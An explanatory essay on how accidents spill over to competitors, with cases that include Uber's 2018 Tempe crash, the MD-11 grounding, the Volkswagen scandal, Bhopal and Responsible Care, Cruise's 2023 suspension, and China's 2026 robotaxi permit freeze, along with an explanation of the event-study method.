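# How One Company's Serious Accident Spreads Costs and Pauses to Its Competitors

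## What does it mean for one company's accident to spread to its competitors?

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its tests the next day. Within ten days, Toyota and the chipmaker Nvidia had also stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads, although neither had a car in the crash. BMW said its project would continue, as the news agency AFP reported in *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018).

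In management research, a spillover is any effect of one company's accident on companies that had no part in it. Contagion is a harmful spillover, in which competitors lose sales, investors or permits because outsiders infer that they share the fault or because rules tighten for everyone. When competitors instead pick up the customers, staff or capital that the company at fault loses, the spillover is called a competitive effect. Later researchers took this distinction from work on bankruptcies. Lang and Stulz (1992), in *Contagion and Competitive Intraindustry Effects of Bankruptcy Announcements*, found that a bankruptcy announcement cut the value of the bankrupt company's competitors by 1% on average, but that competitors gained in highly concentrated industries with little debt.

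A peer is a company in the same industry that had no part in the accident, and a peer pause is a halt that a peer chooses for itself. Peers often share a reputation commons with the company at fault, meaning a reputation that the companies in an industry have in common because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare it to a fishery, which one careless user can damage for all. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, report that after BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one market index of the whole energy industry's reputation fell by 25%.

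Contagion need not be unfair. Sometimes the peers really do have the same defect, and outsiders who mark them down are right.

### Five routes

The most familiar way an accident spreads to competitors is by reducing trust among customers and the public. In December 2017, 63% of US drivers told AAA, the American motoring association, that they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In April 2018, a few weeks after Uber's Tempe crash, 73% did, as Korosec reported in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018). The figure was still 71% a year later, according to AAA's *Three in Four Americans Remain Afraid of Fully Self-Driving Vehicles* (2019). AAA asked about self-driving cars in general, so every developer lost trust. It is harder to say how much of that loss was due to Uber. AAA blamed several incidents, and the share had been 78% in early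 2017, so some of the rise may be normal fluctuation.

An accident's effects can also spread to competitors through investors and insurers. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, underwriters grew wary of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public. Barnett and King cite a broker who said the disaster had given underwriters "an excuse to say no."

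Regulators and legislators can spread costs to competitors even when they know exactly who was at fault. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, traced the Tempe crash mainly to a distracted operator and to Uber's poor safety management. But it recommended that the federal road safety agency require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated driving systems on public roads, and that Arizona require every developer to apply before testing.

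Costs also spread through shared suppliers or components, even when reputation plays little part. In November 2025 an MD-11 freighter belonging to the parcel carrier UPS lost its left engine during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed. Three people aboard and twelve on the ground died, and investigators pointed to a broken bearing, according to the German aviation site aero.de's *FedEx bestellt Boeing 777F und 777-8F* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every MD-11 because it judged the same unsafe condition likely to exist or develop in other planes of that design, according to OPB's *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded* (2025). The grounding, along with shifts in trade policy, hurt the results that FedEx, a competitor that flew the same model, reported the following spring, according to aero.de's *MD-11-Grounding belastet Fedex* (2026).

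The last route is through a competitor's own staff and requires no outsider. Toyota said it was pausing so that its test drivers, who did much the same job as the operator in the Uber car, could "emotionally process" the death. *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash* (Pullen, 2018) reports that Uber dismissed 300 test drivers in Arizona that May. A competitor could in principle have gained by hiring them.

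### Three kinds of halt

News reports often group together halts that different people decided on for different reasons. A company may stop after its own accident, a regulator may order a whole class of companies or machines to stop, or a competitor may stop voluntarily.

After the Louisville crash, all three happened within about a day. UPS and FedEx both said on Friday, November 7, that they were grounding their MD-11s, and the FAA grounded every MD-11 on Saturday, according to PBS NewsHour's *FAA grounds all MD-11 cargo planes following deadly crash at UPS hub* (2025). UPS was reacting to its own accident, while FedEx was a peer with more planes to ground. The airline data service ch-aviation counted 58 MD-11s at FedEx and 26 at UPS. FedEx's decision was not wholly its own idea, because both carriers acted on a recommendation from Boeing, which now owns the MD-11 design, as Hubenko reported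 in *UPS, FedEx ground planes after Louisville crash* (2025). The FAA's order made the grounding mandatory a day later, so its length doesn't show how cautious FedEx was.

The halts of March 2018 can be sorted the same way. Uber stopped its own testing in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto, as Korosec reported in *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident* (2018). Arizona's governor separately suspended Uber's testing in the state, an official order that applied to one company. The startup nuTonomy's halt in Boston belongs with the regulators' halts, even though the city phrased it as a request and a list of companies that "paused after Uber" might well include nuTonomy. The city had asked nuTonomy and another startup, Optimus Ride, to stop, and nuTonomy told Insurance Journal (2018) that it had "complied" with the request. The mayor said the city had put the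 program on hold, according to WBUR's *Boston's Walsh Puts Self-Driving Vehicle Tests On Hold After Arizona Fatality* (2018).

Toyota paused as a peer, but only partially, because it kept testing its semi-autonomous cars on closed circuits. Nvidia is harder to classify because it was both a peer testing its own cars and a supplier of computing technology to Uber. It told Sage and Rai of Reuters that it was stopping "to learn from the Uber incident", and a supplier has an obvious reason to want to know whether its product played a part.

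The sorting matters because only a peer pause is evidence of what an uninvolved company thought worth doing. It also matters because an order to a whole class holds back all the competitors in it together, while a company that pauses alone loses ground to any competitor that carries on, as BMW did.

### How an event study works

For companies listed on a stock exchange, researchers usually measure spillovers with an event study. They compare a share's return around the news with the return they would have expected without it, and call the difference the abnormal return. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) explains that if investors are rational, share prices reflect the effect of an event at once, so researchers don't have to wait years to see what happens to sales.

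McWilliams and Siegel (1997), in *Event Studies in Management Research*, set out the standard procedure. The researcher takes a stretch of trading well before the event, for example from 250 to 50 days earlier, and fits a straight line relating the share's daily return to the market's. The line has an intercept, a, and a slope, b, which captures how strongly the share moves with the market. Then, for the day of the event:

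abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

A hypothetical competitor is worth $2 billion, with a equal to 0 and b equal to 1.5. On the day of another company's accident, the market falls 1%, so the competitor's expected return is −1.5%. Its share price actually falls 4%, so its abnormal return is −2.5%, a loss of about $50 million. Attributing the full 4% to the accident would add $30 million in market value that the competitor would probably have lost anyway.

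Press reports nearly always give the raw fall in share price. Nvidia's shares closed down 7.8% on the day it announced its pause, a loss of more than $11 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018). That figure includes the effect of the wider market's movement that day and any reaction to Nvidia's annual conference, where its chief executive was speaking the same day.

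McWilliams and Siegel list three assumptions behind the method: markets absorb news quickly, the event was a surprise, and nothing else financially important happened to the company during the days studied. Accidents usually meet the second assumption. The third fails most often, as the Nvidia example suggests, and it becomes less plausible with every day the researcher adds to the window.

The method also needs many companies, because share prices are noisy. Barnett and King studied how 92 accidents at US chemical companies affected the shares of other companies with chemical operations. In the five years after Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 1.1%. But the five-day abnormal returns in their data had a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points, so it would take roughly 320 independent observations for a 1.1% effect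 to be two standard errors from zero. Barnett and King had more than 30,000 observations. A researcher with one accident and five listed competitors would have a standard error of about 4.4 points, and could miss an average loss of 8%. These figures are rough, since many of the chemical companies were small and large companies' shares vary less. But competitors' shares also tend to move together, which makes the problem worse because they are not independent observations. McWilliams and Siegel add that one extreme return can determine the whole result in a small sample.

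Event studies of share prices work poorly for young industries because many of the companies are private and others belong to much larger groups. The car parts maker Aptiv, for example, had bought nuTonomy for $450 million a few months before the Tempe crash. If the crash had wiped out a fifth of that value, the $90 million loss would have been under half a percent of the value of a parent worth, say, $20 billion, which is too small for an event study to detect.

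An abnormal return is also a net figure. If investors expect a competitor to lose some permits and gain some customers, the two expectations can cancel out, so the average abnormal return can be near zero even when the effects in both directions are large.

### What makes an industry prone to contagion

A short accident record is probably the largest factor in whether one company's accident spreads to its competitors. Barnett and King draw on the risk researchers Slovic and Weber, who observed that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance because people feel they understand trains, while a small incident in an unfamiliar system can have enormous consequences if people read it as a warning of worse to come. One more rail accident hardly changes anyone's estimate of how dangerous railways are. The Tempe crash was the first in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian,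 so it was a large part of the evidence most people had about the danger of self-driving cars.

The spillover is worse when outsiders cannot inspect the technology. The NTSB identified failings particular to Uber, including weak oversight of its operators, but not until 2019. AAA's respondents answered within weeks of the crash, when they could not know whether other developers supervised their drivers any better. Yue and Ingram point out that even when the information exists, finding and understanding it may take an outsider more effort than it is worth, so the outsider relies on the group's reputation instead.

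The inference is stronger when companies make similar products. In Barnett and King's simplest model, companies that owned a plant in the same narrow branch of chemicals as the accident did 0.88 percentage points worse over five days than other chemical companies. With more controls, the gap shrinks to about 0.6 points. The MD-11 operators are the extreme case, since their products were identical.

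An accident can also spread through permission to operate. Where companies operate under one approval, or at the discretion of one authority, that authority can quickly stop them all, and it may find this easier than working out which of them are safe. Barnett and King note that a common policy is cheaper to administer. Boston's officials later reviewed the companies' safety procedures one by one and cleared both startups to resume just over a week after the request, according to CBS News' *Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*. NuTonomy and Optimus Ride had each lost a week of road testing because another company's car had crashed more than 2,000 miles away.

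## Why do outsiders mark down companies that did nothing wrong, and when do competitors gain?

An insurer who marks down an uninvolved company after a competitor's accident may be reasoning correctly. Suppose several companies use the same new technology, and the insurer doesn't know how safe it is. The insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is unsafe, in which case each company has a 10% risk of a serious accident in any year. There is an 80% chance that it is safe, in which case the risk is 1%. (These numbers are invented.) Before any accident, the insurer's estimate of the yearly risk at one company is:

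(0.20 × 10%) + (0.80 × 1%) = 2% + 0.8% = 2.8%

Then one company has an accident. The unsafe case accounted for 2 of those 2.8 percentage points, so the chance that the technology is unsafe is now 2 ÷ 2.8, or about 71%. The estimated risk at a peer rises to 7.4%, although the peer has changed nothing.

Now suppose investigators find a cause specific to the first company, such as a badly supervised operator. They would find such a cause 90% of the time if the technology is safe and 30% of the time if it is unsafe.

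| What the insurer knows | Chance that the technology is unsafe | Estimated yearly risk at a peer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No accident yet | 20% | 2.8% |
| One company has had an accident | 71% | 7.4% |
| Investigators then find a cause peculiar to that company | 45% | 5.1% |
| Investigators then find no such cause | 95% | 9.5% |

About half of the increase in the estimated probability that the technology is unsafe remains even after the accident's cause turns out to be peculiar to the company. The accident was ten times as likely with an unsafe technology as with a safe one, but a peculiar cause is only three times as likely with a safe technology as with an unsafe one.

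The result depends heavily on what the insurer believed beforehand. If a long record had already led it to put the chance of "unsafe" at 1%, the same accident would raise a peer's estimated risk only from 1.1% to 1.8%. The result also depends on whether the insurer counts the companies that had no accident. If ten companies operated for a year and one had an accident, counting the nine uneventful records means the chance of "unsafe" rises to about 51% instead of 71%. An outsider who ignores those nine records will mark peers down too far.

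### Reputations that companies inherit

The example treats safety as a fixed property of the technology, but companies also choose how careful to be, and outsiders can rarely observe that choice. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models a group's reputation as the result of its members' past behavior. In the model, outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they also judge each member by the group. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if outsiders saw every record perfectly, and no member would have a reason to protect it if they saw nothing of individual records.

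Tirole (1993), an earlier version, worked through the mechanism with corruption as its main example. Some people never cheat, some always do, and opportunists cheat when it pays. In each period everyone meets a new trading partner, who offers either a well-paid task that requires trust or a lesser task in which cheating does less damage. Partners don't always discover past cheating, so a clean record is only weak evidence of honesty. The same group of people could end up mostly honest or mostly corrupt. In a mostly honest group, a clean record is enough to win the better task, so opportunists keep theirs clean. In a mostly corrupt group, partners distrust even people with clean records, so opportunists gain nothing by behaving well.

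Tirole then supposes that cheating becomes unusually profitable for a single period. The opportunists cheat, and because their records are now bad, they have less to lose and keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but partners can't tell them from older members and distrust them too. If the distrust lasts long enough, newcomers also do better by cheating than by being honest, and the group stays corrupt even after everyone who cheated in the bad period has left. A one-period crackdown doesn't reverse this. Tirole offers the result as an example, not a general law, and it requires members to be replaced slowly.

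Management researchers later applied this reasoning to industries, with companies in place of people. On that view, a startup founded a year after a competitor's accident would inherit some of the distrust. Industries are also less able to protect their reputations than the firms in Tirole's model, which dismiss workers they catch doing poor work. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that US antitrust law bars companies from jointly boycotting a careless competitor, and that a company facing punishment under a voluntary program can leave it.

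A shared reputation also creates a free-rider problem. Each company pays the full cost of its own precautions but bears only part of the loss from its carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a precaution costs a company $10 million a year, saves it $8 million in expected accident losses, and saves each of nine peers $1 million. The precaution saves the industry $17 million in total, but it would leave the company that pays for it $2 million worse off, so the company doesn't take it. If all ten companies took the precaution, each would come out $7 million ahead.

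Competitors' losses can be large in total. In the chemical accidents that Barnett and King studied, the average accident cost the company responsible about 1.4% of its market value and each other company in the same line of business about 0.15%, averaged over two decades. Ten competitors of the same size as the company responsible would together have lost slightly more than it did.

A Dow Chemical vice president recalled the lesson of Bhopal as "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt". US nuclear operators founded a joint safety institute, INPO, for similar reasons.

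### When the competitive effect wins

An accident can shrink the whole market and also move customers from the company at fault to its competitors. Which effect is larger depends partly on that company's market share. Suppose it had 20% of the market and half of its customers moved to competitors. Competitors' sales would rise by 12.5% if total demand held steady, so they would still gain unless the whole market shrank by more than about 11%. If the company had only 2% of the market, a decline of just over 1% would cancel its competitors' gain.

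Lang and Stulz found that competitors gained in concentrated industries, which fits this pattern. In the US bankruptcies they studied, from 1970 to 1989, competitors lost more in industries with heavy debt and in industries where their shares had tended to move with the bankrupt company's.

When companies' shares move together, investors probably already saw the companies as exposed to the same forces, so one company's failure was more informative about the others. Debt magnifies the effect of any change in a business's value on its shares. If a company has assets worth $100 million and owes $80 million, a 1% fall in the value of its assets takes 5% off the value of its shares. An indebted competitor may also find it hard to borrow the money it needs to serve customers the failed company has lost.

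In *Industry structure and ripple effects of bankruptcy announcements*, Cheng and McDonald found that surviving airlines' shares made significant abnormal gains when another airline went bankrupt, while surviving railroads' shares made significant abnormal losses when another railroad did. They attribute the contrast to market structure. One plausible reason is that a passenger can often fly the same route with another carrier, while a factory can't easily move to another company's tracks. But the comparison covers only two industries, and many other differences between them could explain the result.

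Lenders respond similarly. According to *Industry contagion in loan spreads*, companies paid significantly higher interest margins on loans taken out or renegotiated in the two years surrounding a competitor's bankruptcy filing. The increase was largest in the middle of a wave of bankruptcies and smaller in concentrated industries. Higher margins may matter more than a fall in share price to a young company that has to keep raising money, because it has to pay them.

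These bankruptcy studies are only a rough guide to accidents. A bankruptcy often removes a competitor or shrinks it for good, whereas a company that has an accident may keep most of its customers. Investors also learn mainly about demand and costs from a bankruptcy, but about a hazard from an accident. Competitors gain from an accident only if customers leave the company at fault and still want the product.

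### German carmakers after the Volkswagen scandal

In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) found that the other German carmakers lost heavily, even though they could have sold cars to buyers who gave up on Volkswagen. It estimates that the scandal cut what consumers were willing to pay for those companies' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and reduced their annual sales by 34.6%.

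They used two methods. One was difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group's sales after an event from the change in the affected group's sales over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a change in fuel prices. The method assumes that the two groups' sales would have moved in parallel without the event. It can overstate a loss when customers move from one group to the other, because a buyer who abandons a German car for a Japanese one lowers the affected group's sales and raises the comparison group's.

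The other method, demand estimation, models how buyers choose among cars with different prices and features. It can measure how buyers switch between brands, and it expresses damage to a reputation as the price cut that would change sales by the same amount. The 34.6% therefore compares the companies' sales with what they would have sold without the spillover, not with the previous year's sales.

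On a $50,000 car, $2,057 is about 4% of the price, yet sales fell by more than a third. A small loss of goodwill can reduce sales that much when buyers have close substitutes from companies outside the distrusted group. Sales may fall less when every available supplier belongs to that group, because customers then have to stay or give up the product entirely.

The companies in the tainted group shared a nationality as well as an industry, but at least one of them may not have been innocent. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice announced a settlement worth about $1.5 billion with Daimler, then the parent of Mercedes-Benz. The government alleged that from 2009 to 2016 Daimler had made, imported and sold more than 250,000 diesel vans and cars with undisclosed emission control devices. Daimler denied the allegations and any liability, according to FenderBender's *Daimler AG to Settle on Emission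 Cheating Allegations* (2020). If the allegations were true, buyers who grew suspicious of Mercedes diesels in 2015 were right, and some of the measured spillover came from correct suspicion. An average across several carmakers can't show whether buyers singled out the one that the government later accused.

### Which peers lose most

Accounting scandals are a useful comparison because they involve no shared machinery. If investors mark down other companies in the industry, they are probably inferring something about how those companies behave. Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, studied 84 cases from 2004 in which a US company had to correct its published accounts because of irregularities. They measured how the share prices of 725 other listed companies reacted on the day of the announcement and the day before. Companies in the same industry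 as the company at fault did 0.27 percentage points worse than companies in other industries, which showed no reaction on average. Only about 1% of the roughly 58,000 pairs of events and companies were in the same industry, so the estimate rests on about 600 pairs.

Large peers lost the most. The effect was statistically significant only for peers with annual sales above about $1.45 billion, and a peer one standard deviation larger than average lost about 0.65%. Paruchuri and Misangyi argue that investors generalize most readily to companies they know. Barnett and King describe older research in which General Motors lost more value when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars than the company making the recall did. Lenox makes a similar point about activists, who may target a company because it is large and visible, even when its record is relatively good.

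The evidence on large culprits conflicts. In the accounting cases, peers lost significantly more than other companies only when the culprit's sales exceeded about $1 billion, and the gap reached 0.64 points for a culprit with sales of about $8 billion. In the chemical accidents, larger culprits did less harm. Barnett and King, whose estimates imply that an accident at a company ten times as large cost other companies roughly 0.85 points less, suggest that large companies handle public relations better. Another possible explanation is that a single accident at a large company is weaker evidence of danger, because a company with fifty plants will have accidents more often than a company with one, even if its plants are just as safe. Accounting fraud is different, because investors don't expect a certain amount of it from every large company.

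Peers seem to lose less when someone in particular is blamed, but the evidence is weak. Paruchuri and Misangyi found no significant loss among peers when the government was already investigating the culprit, but a loss of 0.31% when it wasn't. The difference was significant only on a lenient, one-sided test. They also predicted that peers would lose less if the culprit fired someone over the misconduct, but their data did not support this.

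Diversification may also help a peer. A 2012 study by Vergne found that arms manufacturers attracted less media disapproval when they had expanded into other industries.

Competitors can also lose value for reasons other than guilt by association. Durnev and Mangen (2006), in *Erroneous Accounting and Industry Investment Efficiency*, also found that competitors lost value after a company corrected its accounts, but they attribute the losses to the competitors' own investments. Competitors had used the false figures when deciding what to build or buy, and the correction revealed that some of those investments were mistakes. The competitors that had invested least efficiently lost the most. These companies were worth less than investors had thought, regardless of whether anyone doubted their honesty. Something similar could happen after an accident if competitors had copied the failed design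 or relied on the culprit's published safety data.

### Chemical accidents before and after Bhopal

Barnett and King followed the chemical industry for two decades, through its worst crisis and its attempt to repair the damage, whereas most studies of spillovers look at one moment or one kind of event. They searched news archives for accidents at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000 and found 359 possible cases. They could establish the date, size, location and responsible company for 123. They then removed 15 accidents in which nobody was hurt, 15 that coincided with other important company news, and Bhopal, because it was so extreme. They measured the effects of the remaining 92 accidents across 735 companies with chemical operations.

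Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. That loss rose to about 1.1% in the five years after Bhopal and became negligible after 1989. People in the industry noticed the increase at the time. A Monsanto official complained that every chemical incident had become a national story and that minor spills now made front pages.

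The rise is less certain than the fall. Only 4% of the observations come from before Bhopal, or about four of the 92 accidents if each affected a similar number of companies in the data. Competitors' shares move together, so more than a thousand observations from a few accidents contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would. In Barnett and King's simpler model, the rise is 0.75 percentage points with a standard error of 0.32, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 1.4 points. The later fall, of about 1 point, has a standard error of only 0.15.

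The fall coincided with Responsible Care, a program that the industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched in response to Bhopal. From 1990, every member had to participate. The first part of the program covered community relations and emergency planning. Members gave thousands of plant tours and worked with local officials. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising and upgraded a national center that connects emergency crews with chemical experts.

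Barnett and King found that an accident at a member of the trade association cost other companies about 0.8 points more than an accident at a nonmember before 1990, and about 0.3 points less afterwards. Accidents at nonmembers hurt other companies about as much as before. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the public was gradually forgetting Bhopal, because forgetting should have softened the reaction to every accident. Barnett and King also tested the time since Bhopal directly and found no significant effect.

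Members of Responsible Care got no extra protection when another company had an accident, so membership didn't show outsiders which companies were careful. Membership can do that only if careless companies find it too costly to join and someone independent checks compliance. Responsible Care had no outside certification in those years. Each member's participation protected the rest of the industry, including companies that had contributed nothing.

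That makes it puzzling that any company joined. Lenox cites theoretical work showing that some companies will pay for a program if they expect to lose more from regulation without it, even if others benefit without paying. In the chemical industry, these free riders tended to be small or to make few chemicals, so their absence probably mattered little to outsiders. Big customers may also have pressed their suppliers to take part, although Barnett and King found only anecdotal evidence of this.

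### Less harm or less blame?

Joining Responsible Care did not necessarily make companies safer. In a 2000 study that Lenox later summarized, King and Lenox found that members did not cut their toxic emissions any faster than comparable nonmembers, and there was weak evidence that they cut them more slowly. The companies that joined were generally the dirtier ones, although a few large, cleaner companies joined too. During the program's first decade, companies monitored themselves and the association had no record of expelling anyone. Lenox suspects that some joined to hide poor performance, or because membership might help them show in court that they had not been negligent.

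Together, the two sets of findings suggest that Responsible Care reduced blame more than harm. Barnett and King lean toward this view and think the program worked through outreach and communication. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the fears he once had, but that it was "ludicrous" to expect industry to be safe all the time. Someone who already expects occasional accidents learns less from the next one. But Barnett and King didn't measure how much members communicated, so this explanation remains their interpretation.

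A company could also improve its valves, alarms and emergency drills, and so have fewer explosions, without reducing its toxic emissions from normal operation. Barnett and King measured how much each accident hurt other companies, not whether members had fewer accidents. The program might therefore have prevented some physical harm that neither study could detect. Comparing accident rates per plant, for members and nonmembers before and after 1990, would test this much better than emissions or share prices do.

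Less blame may be a good result if outsiders had been overreacting to minor spills after Bhopal, because better information would then have made their judgments more accurate and spared companies that deserved no punishment. But the fear of being hurt by another company's accident had also pushed the industry to organize. Once an accident at one member cost the others almost nothing, they had less financial reason to check whether that member was careful.

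## What happened to other self-driving companies after one had a serious crash?

Self-driving cars allow a closer comparison than chemical plants, because many of the same companies competed through a series of serious incidents between 2018 and 2026. The harm to competitors varied widely and did not rise with the number of people hurt. Regulators in China froze new permits for every robotaxi company in the country after a breakdown in which police reported no injuries. After a crash in San Francisco badly injured a woman, the largest competitor of the company involved grew rapidly.

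### Uber, 2018

The sensors on Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. According to Bus & Motorcoach News, the software tracked her until the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The operator was looking down toward the center console, where she had put her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car less than five months before the crash, while Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM), used two. Uber's testing unit also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

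Competitors had to decide what to do within days of the crash, but the NTSB did not adopt its report until November 2019. Had they known about these faults earlier, they could have checked their own programs for each one.

Toyota paused only its tests of the hands-off "Chauffeur" mode on US public roads, according to its statement quoted in The Star, although Edelstein wrote in *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash* that it had suspended all US testing. Business Insurance reported that Toyota called the pause a "timeout" for its test drivers and declined to speculate about the cause of the crash. Resting the drivers may well have been sensible, since an attentive human was the last safeguard in Tempe and a distressed driver may be less attentive. But Toyota did not mention in its statements any plan to check its cars or change how it trained or supervised drivers.

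Nvidia, a supplier to Uber, gave a more technical reason, saying it wanted to learn more about the crash before it resumed, Edelstein reports. It kept its manually driven data-collection cars on the road, and on the same day it presented a system for testing self-driving software in simulation. Neither Nvidia nor Toyota named a date or a finding that would end its pause, so it is unclear whether either seriously reviewed its testing or mainly wanted to be seen stopping.

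NuTonomy's halt is the best documented, because a city government both began and ended it. When Boston cleared the company to resume, CBS News described the safety conditions, such as emergency braking on every car, as "still in place", so the review seems to have confirmed them without adding much. In June 2018, three months after the crash, the city let nuTonomy test throughout Boston, having previously limited its cars to the Seaport District. City officials cited the company's strong safety record, according to WBUR (2018). Smart Cities Dive reported that a second person would ride along to monitor the car's systems.

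Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, did not slow down. In the week of Nvidia's pause, it announced that it would add as many as 20,000 Jaguar electric cars to its fleet and open a commercial service in Phoenix by the end of the year. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, said he was confident that Waymo's technology would have handled the situation in Tempe, a claim outsiders could not check. Waymo opened the Phoenix service that December. But a Hyundai executive said his company would move more cautiously.

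The public distinguished between companies much less than city officials did. After the crash, AAA measured a 10-point rise in fear of self-driving cars in general. But hardly anyone could buy a ride in a self-driving car in 2018, so this fear could not reduce sales much. It might hurt companies later, when they applied for permits or tried to attract passengers.

Most authorities left the other companies alone. Arizona's suspension applied only to Uber, and the Tempe mayor's office said he had not asked any other company to stop testing in the city, according to Business Insurance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, received the NTSB's call for mandatory safety self-assessments only in December 2019, according to its reply (NHTSA, 2020). The assessments stayed voluntary for years afterward.

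Uber gave up building its own self-driving cars in December 2020, when it handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Aurora thus gained staff and capital from the company at fault, which is consistent with a competitive effect. But the pandemic had badly hurt Uber's ride business by then, so the crash was probably only one reason for the sale.

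### Cruise, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a person hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The DMV said that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It said Cruise had at first shown officials only video that ended before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

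No major competitor announced a pause. Waymo, which also ran driverless cars in San Francisco, kept operating. The accusation about the video probably helped Waymo, because outsiders could attribute the suspension to concerns about Cruise's honesty as well as its technology.

The DMV had also dealt with individual companies before. A California State Assembly paper describes an earlier case in which a series of errors turned off the driving system of a car from the Chinese company Pony.ai, and the car quickly hit barriers in the road. The resulting recall covered three vehicles. By late 2022, the DMV had restored Pony.ai's permit on the condition that a safety driver was in the car. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked only Cruise to halve its fleet.

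Some new rules applied to every self-driving company. California passed a law in 2024 that lets police, from July 2026, send a notice to the company responsible when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Cruise's crash was one of several reasons for the law. San Francisco's emergency services had also been complaining for months about driverless cars getting in their way. The law added a duty for Waymo but did not stop it from expanding.

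State regulators approved Waymo's paid driverless service in Los Angeles in March 2024, and Waymo opened it to anyone in its service area that November (Hall, 2026, *Zoox Robotaxi Launches in Santa Monica*). By late 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*).

It is much harder to say how much of this growth Waymo owed to Cruise's suspension. Waymo already had permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco before the crash, and Alphabet had the money for more cars. Part of the growth also came in places such as Los Angeles, where Cruise had few or no customers. Waymo's clearest gain was having no comparable driverless competitor in San Francisco for a long time. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in late 2024, as Newser's *Waymo Hits the Highway*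 notes, and cited the increasingly competitive market as one reason. Waymo's lead may therefore have helped make Cruise's exit permanent.

Public trust barely changed after the Cruise crash. In AAA's yearly survey, 68% of US drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, before the crash, and 66% said so in early 2024. The figure had risen 13 points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 55%, without any comparable robotaxi crash, so the Tempe crash may not explain the 10-point rise that followed it.

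### China's rules for everyone, 2025 and 2026

On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric sedan hit a concrete barrier on a highway in Anhui province, seconds after the driver took over from its driver-assistance system. Three university students died. Unlike a robotaxi, a car with driver assistance leaves the human responsible throughout the drive, but carmakers had been marketing the technology as "smart" or even "autonomous" driving.

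Less than three weeks later, China's industry ministry called in the country's carmakers and told them to stop using such terms in advertising. It also told them not to test unfinished features on customers through software updates. Under these rules, every carmaker lost a selling point, whether or not its cars had crashed.

The ministry was arguably right to treat the problem as a shared one, since many carmakers advertised in much the same way. Competitors had to follow the new rules but seem to have had little chance to win Xiaomi's buyers. Xiaomi reported more than 289,000 orders in the first hour of sales of its next model that June, so any loss of customers was short-lived.

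A year later, one robotaxi operator's failure led to a much broader restriction. On the evening of March 31, 2026, about 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that some passengers were stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours and that the cars' emergency buttons were of little use. Several cars were hit from behind. Police reported no injuries.

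In April, Chinese regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits to any company. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the freeze kept operators from adding cars to their fleets, starting new tests or entering new cities. Three government agencies also told local authorities to carry out full safety reviews. Wuhan suspended Baidu's service, but competitors Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally.

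The freeze seems to have restricted companies less than its terms suggest. Pony.ai and WeRide added hundreds of driverless cars in the first months of 2026 and kept their expansion targets, according to Caixin's *China Robotaxi Firms Expand Fleets Despite Regulatory Pause* (2026). The companies may have added some of those cars before the freeze or under permits they already held.

Investors' reaction was also mild. On the day the freeze became public, Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% in Hong Kong, while Pony.ai's and WeRide's fell by around 2%. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and the falls came four weeks after the breakdown, so at most they show how investors reacted to the freeze rather than to the breakdown. Pony.ai and WeRide depend on robotaxis far more than Baidu does, so their shares should have fallen further than Baidu's if investors had expected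 a long freeze.

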